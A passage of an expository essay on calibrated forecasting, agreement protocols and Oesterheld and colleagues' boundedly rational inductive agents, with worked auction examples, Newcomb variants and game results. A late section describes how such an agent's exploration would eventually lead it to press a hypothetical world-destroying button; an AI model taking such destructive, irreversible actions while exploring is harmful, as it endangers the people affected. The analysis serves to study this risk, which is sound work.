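This result covers only regret relative to a fixed action. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong et al., 2026) extends the approach to swap regret for agents whose goals the forecaster does not know. If two numbers describe the outcome, the forecasts for which a given action is best form a polygon, which can be cut into triangles. The forecaster keeps its average error small on every triangle. An agent with k actions that trusts these forecasts has swap regret of order √(kT) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches Blum and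 Mansour's guarantee for an agent that does its own learning, so an agent with little computing power loses almost nothing by leaving the learning to the forecaster.

It is harder to tell from a finite record whether a forecaster deserves this trust. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reports each forecast it receives and is penalised by the squared error. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, lie between ⅓ and ⅔, and are all different. In hindsight, replacing each forecast with what happened would reduce the penalty by at least 1/9 per round, however long the record. Measured swap regret is therefore high even for a perfect forecaster. The problem is even greater for the stricter notion of regret in *Proper Calibeating* (2026), which allows separate replacements for forecasts of 60% and 90%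 even if both led the agent to carry an umbrella.

Bairaktari and colleagues solve this, roughly, by having the agent round the forecasts before acting on them. Many rounds then share the same action, so we can no longer judge each one separately in hindsight. They introduce a measure of calibration error that limits the swap regret of agents who round this way and can be estimated reliably from a sample. This seems a sensible concession, since few decisions depend on very small differences between forecasts.

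### Agreement without Bayesian rationality

Two forecasters with different information may want to use each other's forecasts. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians who started with the same degrees of belief cannot disagree about a claim if their current degrees of belief in it are common knowledge. His proof assumes that both can carry out every Bayesian calculation.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with calibration. Each day a doctor and a predictive model take turns stating forecasts for a patient until the two are close. The model is *conversation-calibrated* if its forecasts are right on average for each combination of its own current forecast and the doctor's last one. The doctor must meet the same condition. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy it automatically. Much simpler reasoners can satisfy it too, and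 Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any model do so approximately.

Agreement follows from a short calculation. Suppose the doctor has said 40% and the model then forecasts 70%. If the model is conversation-calibrated, the outcome occurs in 70% of such cases, so replacing 0.4 with 0.7 lowers the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. In general, if the two forecasts differ by more than ε on at least a share δ of days, the next forecast lowers the average error over all days by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so such disagreement can occur at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

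Two forecasters can need up to 1,000 rounds of conversation in the worst case to agree within 0.1 on 90% of days, but every round of disagreement makes their forecasts more accurate. If they only have to agree on what to do, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), where ε is how far an action may fall short of the best one and δ is the share of days on which they may fail to agree. With both set to 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds. In each round, they state only the action that looks best to them, and they stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best.

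*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) applies the idea to language models that solve mazes together, each seeing only part of the maze. It distinguishes the probabilities a model states from probabilities calibrated for another agent to use, and identifies conversation calibration as the condition that lets the other agent rely on them.

Two calibrated agents can agree on a probability and still miss what they would have learned by sharing their evidence. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin toss, Bob sees another, and they want to predict whether the two results differ. Each gives a probability of 50%, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have been certain of the answer.

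Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a condition that rules out such cases. It requires that whenever some predictor in a chosen class that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, Alice or Bob has a predictor that also beats a constant guess, if only slightly, using their own information alone. Suppose also that each party's forecasts have low swap regret relative to their own predictors, even when measured only on the days when the other has just made a particular forecast. After enough rounds, their forecasts are then about as accurate as the best predictor in the joint class, even though they exchange only forecasts. Alice and Bob's coins fail the condition, because knowing one result doesn't help predict whether the two differ.

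## Bounded rational inductive agents and the testing of promises

With options A and B above, a learner that minimises regret ends up with a reward of ¼ per round instead of ¾, because it compares its reward with what the other option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues base their theory only on the rewards an agent actually receives.

In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options can change from round to round and depend on the agent's earlier choices. The agent cares only about its reward in the current round. In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next thousand days. Under the basic theory, the agent should take the blue box.

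### Promises, tests and records

With each choice, the agent estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* likewise recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. Oesterheld illustrates this with a chess novice who has ten advisers, one of whom might say that a certain knight move gives a 60% chance of winning. The theorist chooses the class of hypotheses, which might be all programs that fit into 8 megabytes or all that run within a given time.

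An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate on average. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then for any margin above zero, however small, the average

(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

over the first T rounds must eventually stay below that margin. Underestimates are allowed.

The other condition is *coverage*. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in every round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends and counting the result toward the hypothesis's *record*, which is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised in them. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the value of the record in the rounds when the agent rejects it falls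 without limit.

An agent can keep rejecting a higher promise only if tests keep showing that the promise is false. One test lowers a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so an agent that rejects a hypothesis forever must keep testing it forever. The agent need not test a hypothesis that recommends an option worth ⅓ when one worth ⅔ is available, if the hypothesis promises only ⅓ and the agent already expects ⅔.

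Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test can favour a worse policy, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. Suppose the agent picks a number and receives it as a reward. On odd days the numbers are 0.2 and 0.4, and on even days they are 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest number. If the agent tests the first policy only on odd days and the second only on even days, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Promises correct for this because, on an even day, the hypothesis that takes the larger number promises 0.9, and an agent that expects 0.6 cannot keep ignoring that hypothesis without testing it.

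Choosing at random which policy to test would also remove the bias, as it does in a medical trial, but Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that works without randomising.

### A digit of pi or a sure amount

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure amount, which is 0.6 in even rounds and 0.3 in odd rounds, or a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. An agent that always takes the sure amount averages 0.45, and one that always takes the digit averages 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits better than chance, the sensible policy is to take the sure amount in even rounds and the digit in odd rounds, which averages 0.55.

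The ban on overestimation does not constrain the agent's choices. An agent could satisfy it by always taking the digit and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, or by estimating 0 every time and choosing as it likes.

The agent must now also cover the hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. Following this hypothesis always yields the promised amount, so its record is zero however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6 in even rounds and at least 0.3 in odd rounds, so they average at least 0.45. Since the agent must not overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.45 in the long run. It can still take the sure amount every time.

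The next hypothesis to add always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests give an average reward of ½, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis too, and the agent's estimates in odd rounds must be at least 0.49. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, neither the long-run average of the agent's estimates nor that of its rewards can be below 0.55. Because the digits are unpredictable, the agent can average that much only by following the sensible policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

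This argument requires the promises to be slightly below ½. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the record of a hypothesis that promises exactly ½ rises and falls, and will at times reach any given negative number. An agent that rejected the hypothesis only at ever lower points of its record would therefore satisfy the coverage condition.

The agent must also choose which rounds count as tests without knowing the digit. Otherwise, it could count only the rounds in which the digit was 0.

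### The Adversarial Offer and Newcomb's problem

A BRIA has no difficulty with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a₀ gives a reward of ½ and a₁ gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. Following the hypothesis "take a₀, promise ½" always yields the promised reward, so the agent's estimates and average reward must eventually be at least ½. Since the agent gets 0 whenever it takes a₁, it must take a₀ in nearly every round.

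Another hypothesis can recommend a₁ and promise a reward of 1, but each test yields 0. The agent may reject this hypothesis as long as it keeps testing it occasionally.

The same reasoning applies to the agent that always takes the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. The hypothesis "take the $10, promise a utility of 1" promises more than the 0.5 that this agent expects. A BRIA has to test it by taking the $10, and the promise turns out to be true.

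In the Newcomb variant with options A and B, an agent that does not randomise gets ¾ whenever it takes A and ¼ whenever it takes B. The hypothesis "take A, promise ¾" is therefore reliable, and a BRIA learns to take A. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, BRIAs generally make the choices recommended by evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what one should expect given that one takes them. Causal decision theorists will count this against the criterion. But it is hard to see how a criterion that uses only the rewards received could support their verdict, since no deterministic agent ever gets the extra money they point to.

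*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes another approach to rewards that depend on the agent's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. The paper applies this to Newcomb's problem with the same $1 and $10 boxes as in Demski's bookmaker argument, but with a predictor that is right only with probability α. For an agent that does not randomise, taking only the large box is worth 10α on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − α). Taking only the large box is better if α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent selects the best policy from full information about the payoffs. If the predictor's mistakes are unpredictable, a BRIA can learn the same policy by trying both options, without knowing that there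 is a predictor.

### An auction among hypotheses

To prove that BRIAs exist, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or the whole of its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate.
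3. The winner pays its bid and receives the agent's reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. One suitable rule gives the i-th hypothesis 1/(n·i²) in round n.

Suppose an agent facing the Adversarial Offer has only two hypotheses. The first on its list recommends a₁ and promises a reward of 1, while the second recommends a₀ and promises ½. Both accounts are empty in round 1, so the hypotheses tie, and we can let the first one win.

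| Round | Boastful account | Modest account | Winning bid | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | a₁ | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | a₁ | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | a₀ | ½ |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | a₁ | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 | a₀ | ½ |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.50 | a₀ | ½ |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.51 | a₁ | 0 |

Each win empties the boastful hypothesis's account, which must then build up to more than ½ from a shrinking allowance before the hypothesis can win again. Its next wins come in rounds 13 and 22. In the first million rounds it wins 28 times, and the agent loses a total of 14 as a result.

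The agent does not overestimate in the long run because the hypotheses pay for any overestimates. Its estimates are the winning bids, so its total estimates minus its total rewards equal the amount the hypotheses have lost in the auction. No account can fall below zero, so the hypotheses cannot lose more than their allowances. Under the rule above, the allowances total about 24 after a million rounds, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.000024.

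Coverage follows from the same accounts. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, it must have less in its account than it promises, since otherwise the hypothesis would have bid its full promise. The hypothesis's account therefore holds less than 1. Its allowances alone would eventually exceed any amount, so it must have lost the rest in tests. A hypothesis never bids more than it promises, so its record is at least as bad as its losses.

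Even a rich hypothesis loses control if a better one is available. If it recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, it will lose the auction as soon as a hypothesis that recommends the $10 has saved more than 0.5. If the rich one promises more to keep the other out, it loses money in every round it wins. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 but promises only 0.8 can profit until one with the same recommendation and a higher promise outbids it.

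Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent needs little more computing time than its hypotheses. The agent keeps the number of hypotheses finite by paying allowances to only a few at first and gradually adding more. In each round it only has to run these hypotheses, compare their bids and update their accounts. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function g(t), the agent can run in time proportional to g(t)·q(t), where q grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld told Filan that the logical induction algorithm is much slower because it must search for prices at which all the traders' orders balance.

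The extra factor q(t) is unavoidable except in some cases, such as when the agent already estimates a reward of 1. If the agent ran as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, because it would never take the recommended option.

### How long the agent takes to learn

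A BRIA can choose badly for any finite number of rounds. How soon the auction finds a good hypothesis depends heavily on the allowance. With the rule above, the tenth hypothesis on the list receives 1/(100n) in round n. If the current winner always bids ½, the tenth hypothesis waits about 3 × 10²¹ rounds for its first test.

An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof and shortens this wait to about 660 rounds. But it gives more money to bad hypotheses, so after a million rounds the limit on the average overestimate is 0.0033 instead of 0.000024. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent that tries everything quickly will find the good hypothesis sooner but spend more time on nonsense afterwards. The wait also depends on luck, because a good hypothesis may lose its first tests by chance and have to save up again.

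The criterion leaves open how to order the hypotheses and how fast to pay them. Like the order of traders in logical induction, these choices don't matter in the limit, but they almost entirely determine how well an agent does over a realistic number of decisions.

### Guaranteed and unpredictable rewards

The digit and the Adversarial Offer are examples of more general results. Suppose that in every round the agent can easily identify an option that gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that Lₜ is easy to compute. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ in the long run, if the BRIA covers all efficiently computable hypotheses. When the agent tests the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ, the reward is always at least as high as promised, so the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely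 many times.

This gives some protection against Dutch books. If the agent can always decline to bet and keep what it has, it cannot go on accepting packages of bets that leave it with less on average. It may still buy both tickets on a binary digit for 60 cents each, but not often enough to affect its long-run average.

A similar theorem covers options with random rewards. If the rewards are independent and their average values are easy to compute, a BRIA almost surely earns at least as much on average as the best such option in each round. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the average value, as in the digit example. When all the options are of this kind, the agent learns to maximise expected reward by testing promises, whereas Savage derived this behaviour from axioms about preference.

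For digits of pi, Oesterheld and colleagues replace true randomness with pseudorandomness, in much the same sense as in logical induction, and limit the computing time of the rules that pick out rounds. The limit must be high enough to include the agent's own computations as well as those of its hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test. An agent that could compute the digits could test the hypothesis "take the digit, promise 0.49" only when the digit was 0. The hypothesis's record would then fall without limit, and the agent could keep rejecting it even though it would have earned ½ on average.

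Promises thus correct for differences between rounds that the hypotheses can predict, but not for every bias in the choice of tests. An agent built by the auction has no reason to choose its tests unfairly, though the criterion would allow it to.

### Estimates instead of degrees of belief

A BRIA does not need a probability distribution. It estimates the payoff of the option it chooses, not the probability of a claim about the world. When it can choose between a payoff equal to a binary digit of pi and a sure payoff of 0.3, its estimate is usually close to ½, the same as for someone who believes to degree ½ that the digit is 1. When the sure payoff is 0.6, its estimate is usually close to 0.6, and it gives no estimate for the digit.

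Degrees of belief can still be useful inside a hypothesis. One hypothesis might be a program that assigns probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule and promises the expected reward of the best option. The agent will follow it if it promises more than its rivals and delivers. The coherence of its probabilities matters only if it affects the rewards.

One could try to recover degrees of belief by making them the agent's options. Filan suggested letting the agent choose among a hundred probabilities for each claim. With de Finetti's penalty, stating x would earn 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim was true and 1 − x² if it was false. For a remote binary digit, ½ earns 0.75 whatever the digit is, so a BRIA will learn to answer ½ in nearly every round. But it will also give every other answer infinitely often, because it has to test hypotheses that promise more. Oesterheld pointed out that these answers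 converge only in frequency, whereas a logical inductor's prices for such digits approach ½.

The estimates also need not be coherent with each other. In any given pair of rounds, a BRIA may expect more from a ticket on "it is sunny and windy" than from an otherwise identical ticket on "it is sunny". Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence logical inductors have. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomises, or nearly randomises, its actions.

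I. J. Good and Hacking could use an agent's degrees of belief to say what a calculation was worth to it, but a BRIA has no such method. A hypothesis that computes for longer will win if its better choices allow it to promise more, but computation lowers the rewards only if the environment subtracts something for it. The limit on running time, which someone has to choose, determines how much any hypothesis may compute.

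### Games between two agents

Each player in a game is part of the other's environment and may be trying to predict the other's choices. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who defects is sure to get at least 0.25, so in the long run a BRIA must average at least that much.

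Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is almost the only restriction on what two BRIAs can learn. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes. They call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. Those results require players to care about future rounds, whereas BRIAs care only about the current one.

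The proof constructs the agents directly. In the construction for cooperation, both players estimate 0.5 in every round. They cooperate in 96% of rounds and test no hypotheses in them. The rest are test rounds of four kinds, each making up 1% of all rounds. In a test round, one player either cooperates or defects, and tests every hypothesis that recommends that move and promises more than 0.5. The other player defects, which is always the worst move for the player doing the testing.

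A hypothesis in these tests therefore gets at most 0.25, and its record keeps falling. Each player averages 0.735, so neither overestimates its rewards. Both are BRIAs, even though a player that defected in an ordinary round would get 1. Neither learns this, because each tests defection only when the other is also defecting.

Cooperation is an attractive result because learners that minimise regret necessarily end up defecting. The theorem also permits one player to cooperate in every round while the other defects in half of them, for average payoffs of 0.375 and 0.875 respectively. In matching pennies, neither fixed move guarantees more than zero, so two BRIAs can settle into a pattern in which one wins only one round in a hundred. The losing player could expect to win half the time by choosing its moves with a private coin, but the criterion doesn't require it to learn this.

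The theorem shows what the criterion allows, but not what an agent built by the auction will do. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing an exact copy of itself will learn to cooperate. Whenever a hypothesis that recommends defection wins one auction, its copy wins the other, so both players defect and get the lower reward. Cooperation can break down if the hypotheses' recommendations become independent, for instance because they depend on random numbers or on different details of what each agent sees. One player can then sometimes defect while the other cooperates.

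In Oesterheld's own experiments, with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Different versions of the paper differ in their results about games, one of which derives Nash equilibrium under extra assumptions. In 2023, Oesterheld was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without carefully adjusting the two auctions to match each other. The criterion is therefore an incomplete foundation for game theory. It removes the contradiction in assuming that both players are rational, but it predicts very little about how they will play.

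### Tests that cost too much

A logical inductor can test a new trader at little risk by giving it a little money and seeing whether its bets succeed. But an agent can test a hypothesis about what to do only by following it. Oesterheld compared this to advice to exercise more. You can ignore someone's predictions about the world and still find out whether they were right, but if you ignore the advice to exercise, you will never learn whether it would have helped.

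This loss disappears from the long-run average, but Demski's world-destroying button is as much a problem for BRIAs as for other agents that explore. If the class contains the hypothesis "press the button, promise 1", a BRIA that estimates less than 1 must eventually press it. Rewards cannot fall below 0, so the disaster counts in the auction as no worse than one losing bet.

The designer can leave out hypotheses that recommend pressing the button, which is consistent with the criterion because Oesterheld and colleagues allow any class of hypotheses. But the designer then has to recognise dangerous actions in advance, without learning from rewards. Excluding a single button is easy, but excluding every sequence of harmless-looking actions that leads to a disaster is much harder.

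A related problem is that the theory is short-sighted, while an agent may need to give up some reward now for a larger one later. If a task consists of separate episodes, the agent can treat choosing a policy for a whole episode as a single decision. For tasks that never restart, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could bid on *discounted* future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after. The winner of today's auction would receive its payment gradually, as the rewards arrived.

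He had not worked this out in detail and saw a difficulty. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred steps may lose the auction at step 50 to one that bids high and does something foolish. It has to lower its first bid to allow for this risk, and may then never start the plan. Selling the whole plan in one auction prevents this, but then the agent cannot easily change course when it learns something new. If other hypotheses may buy the plan halfway through, they can wait and take over only the plans that are succeeding, which again lowers what the original bidder can afford to pay.

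*Economy of Minds* (2026) proves a bound for a similar auction, in which several agents bid at each step of a task for the right to act next. Suppose every bid is within β of the reward that would follow if the bidder acted and all later choices were the best ones. The best agent may bid β too little and the winner β too much, so the winner is at most 2β worse than the best. With a discount factor γ, these losses add up to at most 2β(1 + γ + γ² + …) over the whole task. If β is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the total loss is at most 0.2. This bound does not apply to a BRIA's auction, because the allowance regularly lets hypotheses win with bids that are far from what they deliver.
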